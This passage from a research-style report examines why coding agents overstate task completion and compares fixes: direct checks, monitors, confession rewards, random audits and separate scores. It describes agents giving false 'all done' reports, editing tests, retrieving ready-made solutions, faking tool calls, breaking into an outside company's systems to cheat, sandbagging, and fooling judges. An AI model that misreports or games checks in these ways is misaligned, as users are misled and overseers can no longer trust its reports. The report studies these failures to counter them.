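The 37% figure is more relevant than the 1.8% figure to a company choosing a reward, because even a small false claim can change how a user reacts. The 1.8% figure better indicates how often overclaiming does serious harm. Both may be too low, because SWE-chat omits many sessions whose code users threw away.

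### Possible causes other than user signals

Companies train coding agents to imitate examples and reward them for passing tests and for getting high scores from model judges and human raters. Each of these could contribute to overclaiming.

If tests alone determine the reward, the closing message can't change it. Training then makes the message neither more nor less honest on average, and the model keeps its existing reporting habits. Smyth and colleagues suggest one way a habit of overstating completion could form. If a model nearly always finishes its tasks in training, its reports of completion are nearly always true, so it may learn to report completion without learning to check that it has finished. Such a model would later report completion even on a task too long or tedious for it to finish.

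A judge that reads the closing message gives the model a direct incentive to make the work sound better. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Yang and colleagues cite a similar case involving Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that predicts what an agent will see after each action. It learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions, which raised a judge's scores without making the predictions more accurate.

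Judges do reject some persuasive answers, though. Yang and colleagues also cite a test in which a fixed persuasive answer, with no information about the task, won less than 1% of comparisons with GPT-4. A false completion report is harder to reject because it usually accompanies real work.

Letting the judge see the agent's actions should help, but agents can adapt to that too. Smyth and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their records, and METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

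In a 2024 programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, training made a model's wrong programs more likely to fool students. This is the best-known evidence that human raters cause agents to overstate completion, but the reward came from two easy tests, and the students judged code rather than a closing message. The cause was a weak check, which either a person or a program can carry out. OpenAI's later explanation for o3 involved graders that looked for signs of success, another form of the same weakness.

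Agents could learn to overclaim by imitation, even if nothing rewards it. People tend to publish code once it works, so commit messages and pull request descriptions mostly describe finished changes, and a model trained on them gets few examples of reporting that something is missing. Companies can make this worse when they train on an agent's own sessions and keep only those that passed the tests. Nearly all the remaining reports would correctly describe the work as complete, so the model would have almost no examples of how to report a partial result. This explanation is plausible, but the studies above do not test it.

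These causes predict different results, so experiments during training could help tell them apart.

| Possible cause | What researchers would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Imitation of finished work | The model overclaims before any reinforcement learning, and less after training on examples of candid partial reports |
| Rewards from tests alone | Reinforcement learning changes the rate of overclaiming little on average |
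| Model judges | The model overclaims more if the judge sees only the closing message than if it also sees the agent's actions |
| User signals | Adding a reward based on users' behaviour increases overclaiming, mainly about faults that users find late |

### Whether user signals add to the problem

User signals are probably not the main cause of overstated completion. The 12 models in Smyth and colleagues' study came from seven companies with different products and data policies, and every model misled users in most of its incomplete reviews. OpenAI's explanation for o3 did not involve users. When the Qwen team trained an agent on engineers' reactions, the agent communicated better on failed tasks. User signals could still make an existing tendency worse, particularly where users can't easily check the work.

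Grok 4.6's maker, SpaceX, owns Cursor, which has disclosed more than most companies about training on users' behaviour. Grok 4.6 explicitly claimed full coverage in 9.8% of its incomplete reviews, the lowest rate of any model, but failed to mention the gap in 65.9%, the highest rate. An agent trained to avoid complaints might learn to leave out bad news rather than make a false claim that a user could catch. An agent trained to write short messages might also leave it out, and Cursor has used a penalty for length. Results from one model aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, especially since Cursor has not described training Grok 4.6 on live users.

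After o3's false claims, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues tested three GPT-5.6 models released after that change, and these misled users in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. This suggests that the problem has more than one source, or that honesty learned on one kind of task doesn't carry over well to others. For example, a model may learn to admit that a task is impossible but not that it skipped part of a task it could have done.

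Users also appear to become more dissatisfied once they catch a false report. In the cases Yang and colleagues studied, 40.3% of users' messages expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 17.9% of randomly chosen messages from other sessions. Without the messages that first challenged the report, the figure was still 30.7%. Users spent an average of 4.3 further turns dealing with a false claim. A reward based on follow-ups would therefore include several complaints, although some would penalise the agent's later attempts to fix the problem instead of the false report.

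However, each of these cases began with a user who noticed a problem, so the comparison leaves out false reports that users believed. The broken software could also have caused much of the annoyance.

*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) scores coding agents on how pleasant they are to work with. A language model plays the user, and another model, GPT-5.4, reads the record of the session and gives the score. The definition of pleasantness includes accuracy, so a false claim about the state of the work should lower the score whether or not real users would mind. The scores are therefore not better evidence that users dislike inaccurate reports.

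The judge in AgentLens can see a failed test that the agent's report left out, whereas a developer may see only the report. Its scores therefore reflect what a fully informed reviewer would prefer more than what a developer would. They are also quite subjective. When Podivilov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each compare its own work with the other's, both judges preferred their own model family on pleasantness in 11 comparisons, and in none did both prefer the other's.

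### An experiment that changes only the report

To find out whether users reward overclaiming, a company would need to keep the code the same and change only the closing message. Yang and colleagues propose this kind of comparison for testing automatic evaluators. An evaluator would score an overstated report, a faithful one and one with too many hedges, all on the same work. It should give all three the same score for the task, but score the faithful one highest for reporting. The hedged report matters because an agent could avoid false claims by claiming almost nothing.

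The same design would work with users. In the payment example, a company could take the three finished endpoints and randomly vary the message sent with them, then compare how often developers keep the code, click thumbs-up, complain or return. Giving customers false messages would be unethical, but the company could compare two truthful ones, one that opens with the missing refunds and renewals and one that mentions them in the last line.

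If the more prominent warning raised the share of dissatisfied replies from 20% to 25%, the company would need about 1,100 developers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A coding product with many users could reach that number quickly. The result would show how much users' reactions penalise clear bad news, the quantity *q* in the earlier calculations.

It would not show what a model learns from those reactions. To test that, researchers could train two copies of the same model, add user signals to the reward for only one, and give both the file reviews that Smyth and colleagues used. If the copy trained on user signals hid more of the files it had skipped, that would be direct evidence that user signals cause overclaiming.

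## Adding checks of the work and of the report

A company can improve its reward without first finding out how much user signals contribute to overclaiming. It can check the work directly, score the report separately, audit a random sample of sessions, or wait longer before setting the reward. All four make a false "all done" less likely to be rewarded, but each has drawbacks and can fail.

### Checking how an agent passed its tests

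A program can run tests thousands of times without a person's help, but an agent can pass them by copying a solution or editing the tests. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a training system for coding agents, reports edited test files in 2.4% to 19.4% of cases before the system's developers added defences. The developers then withheld the tests until grading and undid any edits to them. In another 2.5% of cases, the grader had applied the correct solution, so the reward didn't depend on the agent's work.

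The Qwen team tried to stop agents from looking up answers by removing later commits from each project's history and cutting off network access where a task didn't need it. According to *The Verification Horizon*, agents still retrieved a ready-made solution in 4.3% of attempts on the training tasks. Those attempts passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts.

The team therefore added a monitor that reads the record of each attempt, including commands, network requests and opened files. It checks for a list of known tricks, such as searching for the original pull request, and training penalises attempts that match. After each stretch of training, another agent reviews recent attempts for new tricks, and the team adds the recurring ones to the list.

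The table gives averages over three versions of SWE-bench. The last row is the sum of the other two.

| Share of attempts | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests and triggered the monitor | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests without triggering it | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total pass rate fell by nearly eight percentage points, so a company that looked only at test results would have chosen the model that cheated more. But the same monitor supplied both the training penalty and these measurements. If the model had learned a shortcut that the monitor didn't recognise, attempts that used it would count as clean. The regular reviews reduce this risk, but a separate check of the attempts counted as clean would be better evidence.

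A penalty can also discourage honest work if the detector makes mistakes. *HACKTRACE* (2026) penalised suspected cheating during training on coding problems. With one of its detectors, honest passing solutions declined in longer runs with a large penalty. According to the paper, this is consistent with honest code losing more reward from the penalty than it gained by passing, although results varied substantially between runs.

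### Judging work that comes without tests

Developers rarely supply tests for everything they ask for, so a checker has to work out from the request what the agent should have done. The Qwen team built a judge agent for this and tried it on 104 tasks, each to create a whole software project from a written specification. The judge turns the specification into a checklist, checks the project against each item and gives an overall score. The team compared the judge's scores with the results of the original projects' tests.

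At first the judge often read the code without running it and passed code that looked plausible but was wrong. After the team told it to run tests, it mostly tested individual functions, so a project with broken imports could still score well. Sometimes it repaired the code before grading it, or gave reasons for disregarding a failed test.

The team revised the judge's instructions to correct these faults. The share of tasks on which it picked the best of up to four projects rose from 57.9% to 67.4%, then fell to 59.6% when the team added more rules. The instruction to run tests was already in place when the first figure was measured, so these figures don't show how much it helped.

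Claude Opus 4.7 was the best of the four models the team tried as judges, but the projects it passed averaged only 0.615 out of 1 on the original tests. Filtering by a judge still made training data somewhat more useful. A model trained on 9,139 examples that a judge had approved scored 23.5 on a benchmark, compared with 21.6 for the same number of random examples. Training on all 19,050 examples without the judge gave 24.8, so a company with plenty of data might gain more by using all of it.

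For web pages, the team compared judges that looked at code and screenshots with one that clicked through the page. Models learned to get higher scores from the code-and-screenshot judges by writing longer code. This didn't work with the clicking judge because its score depended on what the page did. In the payment example, the equivalent would be a judge that sends a test request to each of the five endpoints.

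### Rewarding an accurate report

Checking the work shows that two endpoints are missing, but it doesn't reward the agent for saying so. *Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a task in which an honest agent has to report bad news. The agent has to write code to sort version numbers, but one of the 17 visible tests fails for every correct solution. The agent must report the result of its last test run, and its reward depends on whether that report matches a record of commands and results that the agent can't edit.

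Before using such a reward, Ghosh checks that honest solutions score 1 and scripted cheats, such as faked test runs, score 0. But the total reward is 1 only if the agent meets every requirement, so an agent that writes faulty code gets 0 whether it reports the failure honestly or lies about it. Ghosh also publishes the score for each requirement, so a company could reward each one separately.

Suppose a company gives an agent 0.2 points for each working endpoint and 1 point for an accurate report. The agent scores 0.6 if it builds three of five endpoints and falsely reports "all done", 1.6 if it builds three and admits the work is partial, and 2 if it builds all five and reports accurately. It therefore has a reason both to finish and to report honestly. Even if a failed attempt to finish would reduce the work score to 0, trying has a higher expected score than stopping at three whenever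 the risk of failure is below 40%, because the agent can still earn the point for an honest report if it fails.

OpenAI tried a form of this separation in late 2025 with a version of GPT-5 Thinking (*How confessions can keep language models honest*, 2025). The model first gives its normal answer. A system message then asks for a *confession*, a second output that lists what the answer should have done, whether it did so, and any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness. That score never affects the reward for the main answer, so admitting a shortcut does not lower that reward.

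In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. OpenAI's wording suggests that this is a share of all responses. If the model broke instructions in half of them, it would have failed to confess to 8.8% of the violations. Most failures to confess came from confusion, for example when instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

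Another experiment used a weak judge to score both the main answers and the confessions. The model had to write sentences of specified lengths, and it learned to fool the judge by writing the required word count after each sentence, whatever the sentence's real length. As training went on, its main answers exploited the judge more, but its confessions became more accurate.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that this happens because admitting a shortcut is easier than inventing a convincing lie. Suppose a correct solution has a 10% chance of passing and a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the judge, so the trick earns more reward on average for the main answer. An honest confession still earns more than a dishonest one if the judge accepts a true admission more than 50% of the time, which is likely when the model can point to exactly what it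 did.

They also found that after training with a newer version of the method, the model was more likely to confess that bad behaviour had made it fail an objective, except in a test for *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing badly. In that test, the model often admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to avoid a rule against deploying models that scored too well. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may honestly answer the questions it is asked and still leave out problems nobody thought to ask about.

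These limits matter for coding agents, which often stop because their own tests pass and they assess the work as complete. An agent that has misread the request can't confess to a mistake it hasn't detected. A judge that can't find a hidden fault may also give full marks to a confession that lists only minor faults.

Confessions don't make the completion report honest either, because the report is part of the main answer. A company could show users the confession, but if their complaints about what it revealed lowered the main answer's reward, that reward would no longer be separate from the confession's reward.

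Confession training also changes the weights that produce the main answer, so it could affect the quality of the agent's work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training honest reporting into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model writes its main answer.

### How much honesty should pay

An admission that pays too little won't compete with a bluff, but one that pays too much brings false admissions. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models to judge whether a Python function was correct. Their reward paid *b* for the answer "correct", without checking it. It paid *r* for "buggy" if the model also gave an input that made the function fail. If the model can find such an input with probability *p*, honesty about a buggy function should pay when

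*pr* > *b*

One model's *p* was 0.735, so *r* had to be at least 1.36 times *b* to reach the threshold. Across three kinds of task, no run above the threshold ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time. But when *pr* was three times *b*, the two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct. A coding agent that was rewarded too much for admitting gaps might similarly report gaps that don't exist.

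It might also give up too soon. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, analyses a mathematical model in which an agent earns *r* for reporting that a task can't be solved. The company checks a share σ of these reports and pays nothing for false ones. If the agent has a probability *c* of being able to solve the task and the effort costs *e*, the average rewards are

report: *r*(1 − σ*c*)

honest work: *c*(1 − *e*)

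With *r* = 0.5, *c* = 0.8 and *e* = 0.4, honest work earns 0.48 and an unchecked report earns 0.5, so the agent gives up on a task it could probably do. Checking 20% of reports lowers the value of a report to 0.42, so the agent does the work. Nobody has tested these conditions when training language models.

A reward only for avoiding false statements would also encourage vagueness. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that claimed to have added a tooltip in seven places, when in one of them it had only prepared the code. An accurate report would list the six finished places and flag the seventh, but the agent could also avoid the false statement by not mentioning the tooltips at all. The reward therefore has to penalise omissions as well as errors.

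It also needs a reliable judge of what counts as overclaiming. Agreement between Ren and Ahn's two models was only 0.21, and at that level one judge could reward a report that another would penalise. Yang and colleagues' detector was more reliable, but they warn that training against an imperfect detector may teach agents to evade it.

### Auditing sessions chosen at random

The signals described so far can miss failures that no user noticed. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) uses reasoning models to analyse how users respond, which can uncover failures that a company didn't know to look for. This method needs a user response, whereas a random audit also covers sessions that ended without one.

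Meta has done something similar with its internal coding agent. In *Wink*, Nanda, Maddila and colleagues (2026) first studied sessions that users had disliked, to learn how the agent misbehaved. They then ran classifiers on 10% of daily traffic, about 8,000 sessions. In a separate random sample of about 43,000 sessions, the classifiers flagged 29%, most often because the agent hadn't followed instructions. None of the categories specifically covered false completion reports, so a company that wanted to measure those would have to add one.

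An audit can give some sessions a higher chance of selection than others. For example, a company may want to examine more of the sessions with complaints because they contain more faults to learn from. It can correct for the uneven selection by weighting each audited session by one divided by its chance of selection.

| Group | All sessions | Audited | Chance of selection | Successes found | Weight |
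|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User complained | 2,000 | 200 | 10% | 60 | 10 |
| No complaint, including silent endings | 8,000 | 200 | 2.5% | 160 | 40 |

The raw success rate in the audit is 220/400, or 55%. This is too low because half of the audited sessions had complaints, compared with a fifth of all sessions. The weighted rate is

(60 × 10 + 160 × 40) / 10,000 = 70%

If the company had instead counted every complaint as a failure and all other sessions as successes, it would have reported 80%. The weighted estimate has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

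The correction works only if every session has some chance of being selected. If users who opt out of data collection have more failures, no weighting of the other sessions will reveal it. The auditor also has to recognise success. Ren and Ahn found that agreement between two models on how a session had gone was 0.63 when the models chose the outcome directly, and 0.81 when they answered narrow factual questions and fixed rules combined the answers. But one of the narrow questions was about overclaiming, so people should still check some of the verdicts.

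Audits are better for checking what a reward encourages than for replacing it. In the earlier calculation, developers discovered 20% of false claims, and candour earned a higher reward only if they discovered more than 50%. If a perfect auditor reviewed a random share *a* of sessions, the discovery rate would rise to 0.2 + 0.8*a*. The company would therefore have to audit more than 37.5% of all sessions to make candour earn the higher reward, whereas auditing a few hundred sessions could show whether false reports were becoming more common.

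### Waiting longer for the label

Waiting longer before assigning a label gives faults time to appear without anyone having to search for them, but it slows training. By the time the label arrives, training on other signals may already have corrected the behaviour that caused a fault or made it much more common.

It also becomes harder to tell which session caused a problem. A developer might run 30 sessions on the checkout code in a month, and a failed refund at the end doesn't show which one left the old provider in place. Ren and Ahn describe a similar trade-off. Records of individual steps show where the agent went wrong but not whether the user suffered. Later visits show that the user had to redo the work, but they don't identify the step responsible.

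A company could keep the quick signals for training and use later outcomes to decide how much weight to give each one. If sessions in which the user immediately moved on need as many repairs as the others, moving on shouldn't earn a reward. Yang and colleagues recommend that a report identify the version of the code it describes and list what remains unchecked, which would make it easier to trace a later failure to the misleading claim in the report.

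### Keeping several scores apart

When a company adds the scores from several checks together, the total can hide a decline in honesty. For example, if completed work has a weight of 0.8 and honesty about unfinished work has a weight of 0.2, with both scored out of 100, a 10-point rise in the completed-work score would offset a 40-point fall in the honesty score.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
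| Tasks completed | 60% | 70% |
| Unfinished tasks reported honestly | 80% | 50% |
| Combined score | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| False reports as a share of all tasks | 8% | 15% |

Version B has the higher combined score, although it misleads users nearly twice as often. If the company kept the scores separate and set a minimum for honesty, it could reject B or fix its reports before release. Ren and Ahn propose a rule of this kind, under which a new version must not get significantly worse on any component.

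Separate scores also find different problems. Of the 107 sessions Ren and Ahn examined closely, 55 were flagged by at least one component, but only 6 by the check for whether the agent had run correctly. The Qwen team found that a judge's quality depends on how it is used. Qwen 3.7 Plus picked the best project more accurately than DeepSeek V4 Pro (67.3% against 54.5%), but the projects DeepSeek passed did slightly better on the original tests.

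Reinforcement learning still needs a single number to increase, so a company can't keep all the scores separate during training. It can apply different rewards to different outputs, as OpenAI did, and use the individual scores to decide which model to release.

### Cost, delay, privacy and short messages

The most obvious objection is that having a judge run the program takes far more computing time than logging users' clicks. The Qwen team reduced this time for web pages by having a model plan all the test clicks at once instead of choosing each one after seeing the result of the last. Random audits take even less computing time because they cover only a sample.

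Checks can also make users wait. Nanda and colleagues avoid this by running their checker alongside the agent and sending the agent corrections when they are ready. In a 15-day A/B test, this significantly reduced how often engineers had to intervene. But a check that finishes after the closing message can't stop the user from acting on a false claim in that message. A company could hold the message until the check finishes only when the agent reports something important, such as a deployment.

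Privacy is harder to solve because an auditor may need to read the customer's code. Ghosh's system replaces secret values with names or with digests (short codes computed from the values), so the record can show that an agent exposed a password without storing the password, but this doesn't hide the code itself. A company could offer customers who refuse to share code a checker that runs on their own machines and, with their consent, returns only the result.

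Many users also want short messages, which is reasonable because a long list of caveats can hide the one that matters. An accurate report can still be short. In the payment example, the agent could write "Charging, saving and listing work; refunds and renewals still use the old provider."
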